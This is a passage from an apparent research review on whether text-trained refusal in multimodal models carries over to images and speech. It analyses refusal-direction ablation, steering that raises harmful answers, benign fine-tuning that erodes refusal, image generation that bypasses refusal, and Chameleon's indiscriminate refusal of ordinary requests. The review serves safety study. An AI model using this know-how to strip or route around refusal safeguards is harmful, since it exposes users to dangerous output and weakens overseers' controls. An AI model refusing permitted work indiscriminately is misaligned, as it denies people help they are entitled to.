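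Correcting the image shift alone does not seem to be enough. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ShiftDC, an existing method for undoing the distortion that images cause, raised average refusal on MM-SafetyBench from 38.08% to about 63%. But on combinations of harmless text and harmless images, Xiao and colleagues found that it increased Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers from 56.68% to 86.49% and made almost no difference in Gemma 3 12B. The two groups implemented it separately, so the comparison is rough. Still, it makes sense that moving the model's internal state back to where text would have put it helps little when the text alone is harmless.

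Detecting the combined harm may be easier than getting the model to refuse it. *Compositional Unalignment* reports that, in models trained to refuse such combinations, the harm can be read almost perfectly from the internal states, but the signal that reveals it does not control refusal.

### How far borrowed refusal reaches

Repairs that reuse text refusal are fairly good evidence of where one part of safety resides. The backbone converts certain internal states into refusals, and images can trigger this if the states they produce fall in the right region. The connector experiment supports this because the backbone stayed frozen, and the steering experiments support it because the steering directions came from text.

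The earlier judgement that an image is harmful is harder to locate. Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to train the model on which images to move, so their success does not show that the backbone could have identified those images without labels. MARS provides better evidence because it used only text labels and still treated unsafe images differently from safe ones, which suggests that part of the judgement also carries over from text to images.

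Image adapters that rely on the text backbone's refusal also inherit its gaps. Zhang and colleagues exclude purely visual harms, such as explicit imagery, arguing that a text backbone never learned to refuse them and so has no refusal to reactivate. The limit may be less strict than they suggest, since MARS raised refusal on unsafe pictures with no harmful text. But many visual hazards can be described in text that the backbone did learn to refuse, so a hazard without such a description would be a fairer test.

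It is also unclear how much the repaired behaviour depends on the text direction. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues pushed the states of harmful inputs back along that direction in the repaired models. The models still refused 55% to 85% of them, so the fine-tuning had probably strengthened refusal in other ways too. Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL refuses about half of the harmful picture requests, but neither the repair study nor the MARS study removed the text direction to see whether those refusals disappear. If they did, text and pictures would share a refusal mechanism. Otherwise, the model would have some other way of refusing images, which training on text alone could leave untouched.

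## Speech front ends attached to text models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ran a test on speech models that is still missing for images. They removed a refusal direction from five models that connect a speech encoder to a text backbone, then measured the effect on the tendency to refuse. Removing the direction inside the backbone sharply reduced this tendency in all five models, while removing one where the speech enters did very little. In the one model where they compared directions found in text and in speech, the text direction worked almost as well as the speech direction.

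This is some of the best evidence for the shared-representation assumption, but speech is also the easiest case for it. A recording of a sentence contains the same words as the written sentence, so a model that recovers the words can then process them as text.

### How a recording reaches the backbone

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, has the usual encoder-and-connector design (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SARSteer*). Its encoder is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and produces vectors that capture speech sounds, timing and intonation. The connector, which speech researchers usually call a projector, maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to the 4,096 that the backbone uses.

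Some speech models also give the backbone a transcript of the recording. In DeSTA2.5, one of the five models that Foo and Lee tested, speech-recognition software produces the transcript, and the backbone receives it alongside vectors from an audio module. The developers also kept the backbone frozen. Refusal behavior learned from text hardly needs to transfer to speech in such a system, because the backbone receives the request as text.

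Refusal learned on text could also work unchanged in a model that receives no transcript. If the backbone's early layers convert the audio vectors into the states that the same words would have produced in writing, the later layers receive familiar input. This is plausible with Whisper because OpenAI trained it to transcribe speech, so its vectors carry a lot of information about words.

### How often models refuse speech and text

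OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains one of the few direct comparisons by a developer of a model's safety in text and speech. OpenAI converted its text safety tests into synthetic speech and scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The share of answers without unsafe content was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for speech. The share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.81 for text and 0.82 for speech. An appendix gives higher safety scores, 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech, without explaining why they differ from the main results.

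OpenAI concluded that its safety training on text had carried over to audio. However, it trained GPT-4o end to end as a single network on text, images and sound, so GPT-4o is not an adapter-based model. The scores also measure only behaviour, not the location of the refusal mechanism. Some harms have no written equivalent, and OpenAI had to train GPT-4o separately not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals of such requests from 0.83 to 0.98.

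More recent documents are less useful for this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares new voice models with their predecessors, but not with text. On deliberately difficult synthetic speech about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97, up from 0.63. On difficult prompts from real users it also scored 0.97, up from 0.74, but the card describes transcribing those recordings before generating responses and does not make clear whether the model received the audio or the transcript. OpenAI cautions that good results on synthetic prompts "may not translate to production behavior". GPT-Live-1 also had its own safety training and could delegate harder work to other models during the tests, so its scores do not measure refusal inherited from a text model. Google DeepMind's model card for another voice model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists the types of safety evaluation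 the company carried out but gives no refusal rates for speech or text.

The gap between spoken and written requests can be much larger in open models, depending on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues converted several sets of harmful requests to speech and found that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6% of those from FigStep but only 2.88% of those from AdvBench. Qwen2, a text-only model from the same developer, gave harmful answers to 10.0% and 0.38% of the written requests, respectively. AdvBench is old and very widely used in safety research, which may explain why models refuse its requests so reliably. This affects how to interpret the localization study, because 498 of its 588 harmful prompts came from AdvBench. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request in that study's baseline test but gave harmful answers to 42.0% of the spoken FigStep requests.

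### Removing the direction at different points

Foo and Lee paired each of their 588 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read all the prompts aloud. The researchers computed a direction at each layer from the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless speech. For their main test, they left four of the 14 categories of harm out of this calculation and measured the effect of ablation on the 238 pairs in those categories.

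They measured refusal by the model's scores for its first output token. R is a set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I'm" and "Unfortunately", and C is a set that typically opens a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". If z_t(x) is the model's raw score for token t after prompt x, the refusal margin is

G(x) = log Σ_{t∈R} e^{z_t(x)} − log Σ_{t∈C} e^{z_t(x)}

The margin is the logarithm of the total probability of the refusal openers divided by that of the helpful ones. At a margin of 0, the two sets are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on the harmful recordings was 6.85, so a refusal opener was about 940 times as likely as a helpful one.

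The table shows how much this margin changed when the researchers removed the direction from one place at a time. The backbone has 28 layers.

| Place of ablation in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Ablation at layer 16 divided the ratio by about 1,200, while ablation at the projector changed it by about 1%. Ablating random directions had almost no effect anywhere. Restoring each prompt's original score along the layer 16 direction after ablation recovered 95% of the lost margin.

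The model could have used the recordings despite the tiny effect at the projector. In a small test with 16 clips, replacing the encoder's whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7. Each vector at the projector covers only a short stretch of sound, and the researchers averaged over the whole clip to find a direction. A request's meaning depends on how its words fit together, so there was little reason to expect one direction at this point to capture it. The same test on the embeddings of written words might also find almost nothing. Foo and Lee therefore limit their conclusion to the directions they tested and leave open whether the audio pathway contributes in a more complicated way.

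To compare speech with text, they gave Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone the same prompts in writing and computed a second direction. When the model processed speech, removing this text direction had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. When it processed written prompts, removing the speech direction had 0.73 of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. So the text direction captures nearly all of the speech direction's effect on refusal of spoken requests, but refusal of written requests seems to depend partly on something the speech direction misses.

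An internal transcript that the backbone treats as ordinary text would explain this well. Exact wording is not the whole explanation, because ablation still had 75% of its usual effect on 47 recordings of paraphrased requests. But every recording in the main test was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the experiment cannot distinguish such a transcript from a general representation of harmful requests.

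### Why readable harm is a poor guide

A probe would have been misleading about where refusal depends on this information. Scores along the fitted direction separated harmful from harmless recordings almost perfectly at every backbone layer where the researchers intervened, including layer 8. The AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.997 at each of these layers. Yet ablation at layer 8 had only about one-seventieth of the effect of ablation at layer 16.

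One reason may be that the task was too easy. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the researchers generated the harmless ones from a fixed set of templates, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising the templates.

Later layers may also rebuild what the researchers removed. The words of the request are still present at other token positions and in other parts of the state, so a model that loses one direction at layer 8 can detect again by layer 16 that the request is harmful. Foo and Lee tested this by removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, which lowered the margin by 6.01. That fits with repair, but removal at layer 15 alone already has a large effect and could account for most of the drop. A better test would stop the removal at layer 12 or 13.

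### How much of the effect is about harm

The templates also make the main result harder to interpret, because the size of the effect depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. When they recomputed the layer 16 direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of ablation shrank by roughly three-quarters, from −7.10 to −1.79. The smaller effect still makes a refusal opener about six times less likely relative to a helpful one, and it is far larger than the recomputed effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

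Another check casts some doubt on the smaller figure, 1.79. Foo and Lee computed eight directions from differences between two groups of harmless prompts. Removing these moved the margin by 0.47 on average, but in one case by 1.89. They describe this check as ambiguous and call the original direction "refusal-linked" rather than specific to harm. The transfer figures of 0.99 and 0.73 come from the original prompt pairs, so they may partly reflect a representation of the prompts' form that speech and text share.

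The other four models showed the same contrast between the backbone and the point where speech enters, but their answers changed much less consistently than their margins.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change after ablation | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 0.60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 0.49 |
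| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 0.24 |
| Ultravox | 0.83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0.87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0.00 |

Part of the variation may come from differences in the models' starting margins. Subtracting 7.69 from Ultravox's margin still leaves it well above zero, so most of its answers should still open with a refusal. However, the margins and the changes come from separate runs, and DeSTA2.5 is an exception to the pattern, with less margin left than Ultravox but no harmful answers. A model can also open with a helpful word and then decline, or give an answer too vague to count as harmful.

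The results for two of the models are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The researchers computed Audio Flamingo 3's direction on the same prompts they used to test it, so the size of its effect cannot be compared with the other models' effects. DeSTA2.5 receives the request as text as well as sound, so removing a direction from its audio vectors could not have hidden the harmful words.

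All the speech was synthetic. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three other synthetic voices, but nobody has repeated the experiment with human recordings.

### Why steering appeared to fail on speech

A study by Lin and colleagues, first released in October 2025, seems to contradict these results. They built steering vectors from speech with two methods used on text models, and both vectors made Qwen2-Audio less safe. Harmful answers to the spoken FigStep requests rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one vector and to 90.8% with the other. They concluded that safety steering is not workable in the internal states for speech.

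For one of the vectors, the order of subtraction explains much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues computed

v = (mean state for harmless speech) − (mean state for harmful speech)

and added it to the model's states. The aim was to move harmful requests towards the safe region. Foo and Lee subtract in the opposite order, and adding their direction to harmless requests raised the refusal margin by 7.24. Adding v should therefore make refusal less likely, since a state that looks more like a harmless request gives the model less reason to refuse. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-Omni, and there v raised harmful answers from 42.0% to 58.8%. This looks less like a failure of steering on speech than like successful steering in the wrong direction.

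The other vector is the mean state of refused harmful requests minus the mean state of answered ones, so adding it should encourage refusal. It reduced harmful answers in Voxtral, from 34.0% to 26.8%, and in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which had no instruction training, from 62.8% to 46.4%. But harmful answers increased in the other four models where the researchers tried it. Small samples may be part of the reason. The researchers had only 100 harmful recordings to divide into refused and answered, and a model such as Qwen3-Omni, which rarely gives harmful answers, would leave very few in the answered group. That imbalance cannot explain the increase in the instruction-trained Qwen2-Audio, where the groups should have been of similar size. The order of subtraction also does not explain why the first vector reduced harmful answers in the base version of Qwen2-Audio.

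The studies differ in other ways. Foo and Lee removed a direction at one layer and looked at the first token, whereas Lin and colleagues added vectors across layers during generation and judged the whole answer. But these differences alone cannot explain the failure, because Lin and colleagues' own method, SARSteer, adds its vector in the same way and works.

SARSteer's steering vector is the difference between a model's average states when given harmful recordings with and without the added text "I cannot assist with that". To limit over-refusal, the researchers removed the ten main directions along which the states for harmless speech vary. Harmful answers to spoken FigStep requests fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio, but the improvement was smaller in Qwen2.5-Omni (42.0% to 31.2%) and Voxtral (34.0% to 30.0%). This behavioural evidence also suggests that a refusal signal from text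 can act on speech, though the effect varies a lot between models.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of the speech vectors to how Qwen2-Audio's internal representations are arranged. Harmful and harmless speech formed separate groups from the earliest layers, whereas harmful and harmless text overlapped at first and separated later. They argue that this leaves no path from one group of recordings to the other. But the difference between the two groups' averages can be computed however far apart the groups are. The early separation is also a little odd, because the harmless requests were close rewordings of the harmful ones. It could partly reflect differences between the recordings that are unrelated to safety.

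### What harmless audio training does to refusal

Even if a speech model relies on its backbone's text refusal, that refusal may not be equally robust for speech and text. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions and then tested them on harmful spoken requests. They froze the audio encoders and trained only the backbones, so any change in refusal had to come from the backbones.

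The outcome depended heavily on which harmless questions they used. They ranked the questions by similarity to harmful prompts, measured by wording, by sound or by the model's own encoder, and trained on the closest quarter. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed counted as close to a request about hacking a corporate network. The table gives the percentage of spoken AdvBench requests that received harmful answers.

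| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest by own encoder | Closest in wording | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 58.08 | 87.12 | 34.62 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 20.19 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | 9.42 | 23.46 |

The 87.12% is an extreme case. Training on a random quarter of the questions hardly changed Kimi-Audio. When the researchers added café noise to the clips they had chosen by wording, the rate after training was only 0.96%. General ability changed much less than safety. On a reasoning test, badly affected versions of the three models scored between 5.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the originals.

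Roh and colleagues argue that the damage depends on how each model connects its encoder to its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output through a two-layer projector, Kimi-Audio combines two encoders, and Qwen2.5-Omni, as they describe it, passes the encoder's output to the backbone unchanged. These differences could explain why similarity in sound predicts damage in Qwen2.5-Omni but not in Audio Flamingo 3, whose projector may discard details of the voice.

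However, differences in learning rate seriously confound the comparison. The rate was ten times as high for Kimi-Audio as for Audio Flamingo 3, with Qwen2.5-Omni in between, and the models' worst results follow the same order as their learning rates. The description of Qwen2.5-Omni is also debatable, since Foo and Lee identify a projector in that model.

Comparing text and audio training within each model avoids the difference in learning rates. The researchers also trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on written transcripts of the questions they had chosen by wording. In Audio Flamingo 3, the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests was 2.12% after training on text and 20.19% after training on the recordings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on text, at 16.35% against 9.42%. If a spoken question and its transcript produced the same states throughout the backbone,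 the two kinds of training should have had similar effects. Both models use Qwen2.5-7B as their text backbone, so the difference between them probably comes from what their developers built around it or from later training.

Internal measurements in Audio Flamingo 3 match its behaviour. The average score along a refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to about 34 after training on the recordings, but stayed near its original level after training on text. The equivalent measurement in Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had only one harmful answer for computing the "answered" side of the direction. These scores show that a measurable refusal signal faded, but the researchers did not restore it to test whether refusal came back.

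A written system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers on AdvBench to 0.00% in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni, even in versions where training on recordings had badly weakened refusal. The models could therefore probably still recognise harmful speech after they had stopped refusing it, although the test counted only harmful answers and would not have revealed a model that refused everything. All the harmful requests were spoken, so the results don't show whether training on recordings also weakens refusal of written requests.

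## Models pretrained on images and text together

Adapter-based models inherit refusal from their text backbone. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that refusal directions taken from text can make these models refuse more harmful images. An early-fusion model has no such backbone, so its safety training comes after the joint pretraining, and is still mostly in text.

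Published tests provide little evidence about whether that later training spreads to images. They cover few true early-fusion models, and the two with detailed results, Chameleon and Emu3, are at opposite extremes. The evidence is clearer for models that also generate images. In these models, refusal learned in text often can't take effect because the software skips the point at which the model could decline.

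### How pictures enter the shared network

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) built early-fusion models with very few parts for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. Their software cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list p of 588 numbers, and one learned matrix W turns it into a vector

e = Wp

of the same length as a word's embedding. These vectors take their place in the sequence among the surrounding words, and the first layer processes them all together. Unlike text positions, the patches of a picture can all draw on one another.

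The network then learns to predict the next token. The main training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with pictures among the text, and 10% plain text. Training adjusts W and every layer above it at the same time, so images are never added to a finished language model.

Chameleon and Emu3 use discrete image tokens instead. A separately trained image tokenizer turns each part of a picture into a vector z and compares it with a fixed list of vectors c₁, c₂, … c_K. It keeps only the number of the closest entry:

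token = the k that minimises ‖z − c_k‖

That number becomes a token in the model's vocabulary, like a word. The model can then predict image tokens as it predicts text, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into pixels, so the same network can both interpret and generate images. The rounding loses visual detail, which is why, according to An and colleagues, leading models that only need to understand images mostly use continuous vectors.

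A model that uses one network for images and text can still process them differently. Shukor and colleagues also trained a version in which each layer has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to one of them. The design did not require the router to separate images from text, but many experts came to specialise in one or the other, especially in the first and last layers. Experts in the middle layers were more often shared between the two. Harwath and colleagues similarly found that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B acted as separate encoders. If refusal forms in the middle layers, a text training example has a reasonable chance of also changing how the model responds to images, but Shukor and colleagues did not test refusal.

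### Chameleon and Emu3

Meta introduced Chameleon in May 2024. Its largest version has 34 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* reported that Chameleon matched text models such as Mixtral 8x7B on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, and could mix text and pictures in one answer. Meta later released it for research with some limitations, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*. Chameleon is now mainly of historical interest, but it is one of the few early-fusion models with safety training that outside researchers have tested in detail.

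Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, giving 16 models up to 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. An answer counted as safe only if an automatic judge found it harmless both given the request and on its own. The table gives the percentage of safe answers and, for Chameleon, the percentage that the judge labelled as explicit refusals. It includes Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-based model with safety training, for comparison.

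| Where the harm lies | Chameleon, safe | Chameleon, refused | Emu3, safe | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question | 98.9 | 98.5 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| Picture only | 98.9 | 94.4 | 22.1 | 89.7 |
| Question only | 99.6 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 95.8 |
| Only the combination | 99.0 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 92.4 |
| Text request, no picture | 99.8 | 45.6 | 17.3 | 98.7 |

Chameleon had the best overall score of the 16 models, at 99.31%, but this is unlikely to reflect an understanding of harm, so it is probably not strong evidence for early fusion. Chameleon refused 93.0% of requests in which the picture and the question were harmless separately but harmful together, while Qwen2.5-VL refused 0.6%. This kind of harm is usually very hard for models to detect, so a simpler explanation is that Chameleon refuses most questions that come with a picture.

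Chameleon's scores on ordinary tasks are further evidence of what Peng and colleagues call indiscriminate refusal. It got 24.5% on a general test of multiple-choice questions about images, roughly what guessing among four options would give, but 50.8% on a test of general knowledge in text. Poor vision could also explain part of the low image score, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it contains no harmless requests. Either way, many of Chameleon's refusals probably don't depend on what the picture shows, so they are weak evidence about whether it learned from text which pictures are dangerous.

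The apparently lower refusal rate on plain text is also uncertain, because the judge seems to miss many refusals in this task. It labelled only 27.3% of the text-only Qwen2.5's answers to the same requests as refusals, although Qwen2.5 gave 94.2% of its first-token probability to words that begin a refusal.

Emu3 also represents images as discrete tokens, but only 38.75% of its answers were safe, and it refused 1.66% of requests. Peng and colleagues classify Chameleon as safety-aligned and Emu3 as not. They also list a Llama text model as Emu3's backbone, which may refer only to its architecture. Two models are a tiny sample, but a 60-point gap between such similar designs suggests that safety training matters far more than how the model takes in images.

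### How much does unification cost?

Peng and colleagues argue that combining image understanding and image generation in one model makes it less safe. One of their main examples is Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that does both. Janus-Pro builds on a DeepSeek text model and uses separate visual pathways for reading and generating images, so it is not strictly an early-fusion model. They find that it gives many fewer safe answers than the chat version of DeepSeek-VL, an image-reading model built on the same text model.

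Their own results include a better comparison. DeepSeek-VL also has a base version, which Peng and colleagues do not mark as safety-aligned. These are the percentages of safe answers:

| Where the harm lies | DeepSeek-VL Base | DeepSeek-VL Chat | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and question | 68.1 | 80.7 | 63.1 |
| Picture only | 33.4 | 83.3 | 32.3 |
| Question only | 61.0 | 66.7 | 46.0 |
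| Only the combination | 88.5 | 90.8 | 80.3 |
| Text request, no picture | 64.8 | 97.8 | 63.5 |

Janus-Pro scores almost the same as the base version on harmful pictures and on plain text. It does clearly worse when the harm lies only in the question or only in the combination of picture and question, so training it to generate images may have made it less safe. But most of the 34-point gap that Peng and colleagues report on plain text disappears in this comparison, because it reflects training that the chat version received and Janus-Pro apparently did not.

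The evidence that multimodal training weakens safety is stronger for models that started from a safety-trained text model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 98.1% of harmful text requests safely. Three image-generating models built on it scored 89.4% (Show-o2), 66.0% (Tar-7B) and 51.4% (Bagel). The requests contained no images, so poor vision cannot explain the lower scores.

Peng and colleagues also measured the probability that the first token of an answer would be a word that opens a refusal. It fell from 94.2% in Qwen2.5 to 17.3% in Tar-7B and to less than 0.002% in Bagel. Further training had eroded the refusal behavior these models inherited, much as vision training did in Llama-2-Chat. Because this is a measurement of the model's output, we can't tell from it whether the internal refusal direction disappeared or just stopped being triggered.

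Absolute rates in this benchmark are less certain than the differences between them. When Peng and colleagues repeated the scoring with a much larger judge, the share of answers rated harmful in context rose from 23.3% to 31.2%.

### When the answer is a picture

A model answering in text can decline by starting with words such as "I cannot", but image generation often removes that option. In Janus-Pro's standard image-generation mode, the software inserts the token that marks the start of an image, and the model continues from there. Safety training that works mainly through the first few words of an answer can do very little at this point.

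Emu3, Janus-Pro, Harmon and Show-o2, among others, refused none of Peng and colleagues' 390 requests for unsafe images. Roughly 66% to 76% of their pictures still counted as safe, but poor drawing ability may explain much of that. JanusFlow, a smaller relative of Janus-Pro, had the highest share of safe pictures and the lowest score for drawing ability.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested more directly whether refusal learned in text carries over to image generation. They used feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a phrase rarely used for them. They then trained it, on text alone, to refuse requests for pictures of feet and accept requests for other pictures. Both rounds changed only the language backbone, so any mismatch between the model's text and image behavior had to arise within a single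 network.

The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare phrase. It never refused the harmless requests. When the software inserted the start-of-image token, the model could still draw feet, so the refusal training had not removed the ability. These figures are averages of three training runs. Refusal rates varied a lot between runs, but in every run the model refused fewer of the requests that used the rare phrase.

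A text-only model might also fail to refuse a synonym missing from its training examples, so this gap is partly an ordinary failure to generalise. But Janus-Pro had learned what the phrase meant only by drawing it, and other experiments in the paper suggest that the model can't reliably use such knowledge when it writes. After learning to draw portraits of 600 invented people from their names, Janus-Pro and Harmon drew the right features but described them little better than by guessing. A useful control would be to teach the model the phrase's meaning in writing as well and measure how much of the 65-point gap remains.

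The best figures for commercial systems come from *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,802 cases. *UniSAFE* starts with a description of a harmful result and rewrites it for several tasks. For example, the same image might be requested directly, as an edit to an innocent photograph, as a combination of several photographs, or through a series of small edits. Three language models judged each output, and their average severity ratings correlated at 0.96 with human ratings. The table gives the percentage of cases that produced harmful output.

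| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Bagel | Nexus-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to picture | 26.4 | 44.0 | 66.8 | 42.6 |
| Editing a picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Combining pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | – | 28.2 |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 19.4 |
| Text to text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Picture to text | 5.5 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 42.5 |
| Picture and text to text | 12.7 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

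GPT-5 produced harmful pictures far more often than harmful text. The gap was smaller for Gemini, and Nexus-GEN produced harmful text more often than harmful pictures. Nexus-GEN's low rates of harmful pictures on the harder drawing tasks may only mean that it could not do those tasks.

The drawing and writing tasks also use different sets of harmful targets and cover different kinds of harm. There are 781 targets for drawing, each used in four tasks, and 1,226 for writing, each used in three. Comparisons among the drawing tasks are therefore well controlled, but comparisons between drawing and writing are much less so. Lee, Cho and colleagues also used different Gemini models, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the drawing tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the writing tasks.

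The researchers also recorded where refusals came from. For text answers, GPT-5 itself wrote most of its refusals. For pictures, every refusal from GPT-5 or Gemini was a system-level block, meaning an error message or no output. The researchers suspect additional safety filters around the image generator. If they are right, much of the protection for pictures lies outside the network, and studying the model's internal states would not reveal it.

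A model can also have a low rate of harmful output without refusing anything. The severity scale gives 0 to a refusal, 1 to a harmless answer, and 2 or 3 to a harmful one. Show-o, an early open model, produced no harmful answers in the picture-to-text task, and its average severity was exactly 1.00. It therefore refused nothing but failed to write anything harmful. Its successor, Show-o2, produced harmful text in 13.2% of picture-to-text cases. In text-to-text cases, the rate rose from 15.5% for Show-o to 54.1% for Show-o2. Show-o2 has a stronger text backbone, so the increases could come from greater ability, weaker safety training or both.

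### One corrupted input

Early mixing could create another problem if a corrupted picture can distort how the model processes the words around it. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared early and late fusion in small classifiers, not language models, while altering one input in the way most damaging to the model.

Researchers altered one frame in the input to a convolutional network that recognised actions from a few video frames in the UCF-101 dataset. With two frames, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 16.3% when the network received the frames joined together (early fusion), but only from 72.4% to 46.9% when it processed each frame separately and averaged the results (late fusion). With five frames, accuracy fell to 22.5% with early fusion and 67.0% with late fusion, although averaging five results dilutes the effect of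 one bad frame.

The other test used a small transformer that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative from video, sound and text. With altered sound, the early-fusion model was right 15.9% of the time and a late-fusion model 56.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the altered sound was pushing the early-fusion model toward the wrong answer. The gap was smallest with altered text, where the early-fusion model was right 27.5% of the time and the late-fusion model 39.1%.

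Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that late fusion protects the clean inputs because the network finishes processing them before combining them with the bad one. That explanation does not fully apply to today's models. In an adapter-based model, the encoder's output still mixes with the text throughout the backbone, so the text gets no more protection than in an early-fusion network. The result is only a reason to test early-fusion language models for this weakness.

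Discrete image tokens add a weak point, because every picture must pass through the tokenizer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tested FuseLIP, a family of early-fusion models that match images with text, and found no robustness to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in the picture. Retraining only the tokenizer to resist such changes made the models much more robust. The tests measured classification and retrieval, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal. They do show that a model with one shared network can still depend on a separate image tokenizer. If that tokenizer stays frozen, text-based safety training would leave it unchanged.

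### The case for early fusion

Developers choose a design mainly for cost and ability, and here early fusion does well. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare it with late fusion, in which a separate image encoder processes the picture first. They trained both designs from scratch and described the resulting loss, a measure of prediction error, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

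where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049 for both designs. Ten times the computation therefore lowers it by about 11% either way.

With ten times as much computation, the best model size grows about 3.4-fold for early fusion and about 4.3-fold for late fusion. Smaller models take less computation to run, and early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. The two designs scored nearly the same after fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, with the early-fusion model averaging 47.6 on a set of image-question tests and the late-fusion model 46.8.

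An existing text model still gives developers a head start. Models trained from scratch matched one that began from a text model on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they could need up to a trillion to match it on text and mixed documents. This may be one reason encoders remain common. However, An and colleagues list newer models that use discrete tokens throughout, such as LongCat-Next and LLaDA2.0-Uni, both from April 2026. Neither was in Peng and colleagues' benchmark or in *UniSAFE*.

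### A fair test of fusion

None of these safety results isolates the effect of early fusion. Chameleon, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL differ in training data, size, ability and safety training as well as in how they process images. These other differences could hide all but a very large effect of fusion. In DeepSeek-VL, for example, the chat version's rate of safe answers to harmful images is 50 points higher than the base version's, although both have the same architecture.

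Shukor and colleagues' early- and late-fusion models come closest to the matched pair that researchers need because they share data and computing budgets, but the study measured only capability. To test safety, researchers could fine-tune both models on the same image instructions, then use the same text-only examples to teach both to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they could give each model harmful and harmless requests, presenting each request both in words and in pictures.

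The harmless requests matter because a model like Chameleon would otherwise look perfect. One suitable score is

T = (refusal of harmful pictures − refusal of harmless pictures) / (refusal of harmful text − refusal of harmless text)

A model that refuses 80% of harmful text, 5% of harmless text, 50% of harmful pictures and 5% of harmless ones scores 45/75, or 0.6. If it refused 94% of all pictures regardless of content, it would score 0. The researchers would also have to check that both models can name the hazard in each picture, which could be difficult with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They would need several training runs of each design, given how much refusal varied between Aerni and colleagues' runs.

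A higher T for the early-fusion model would mean that mixing pictures and words from the start helps text refusal to spread, but it would not show how. To find out, the researchers could remove the text-derived refusal direction from both models and see whether they stop refusing pictures, as Foo and Lee did with speech. They could also add a model that learned to refuse in text before it saw any images, and compare it with a late-fusion model that had the same data but learned to refuse after seeing images. This would separate the effect of when safety training happens from the effect of fusion.

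## Ten vision-language models compared neuron by neuron

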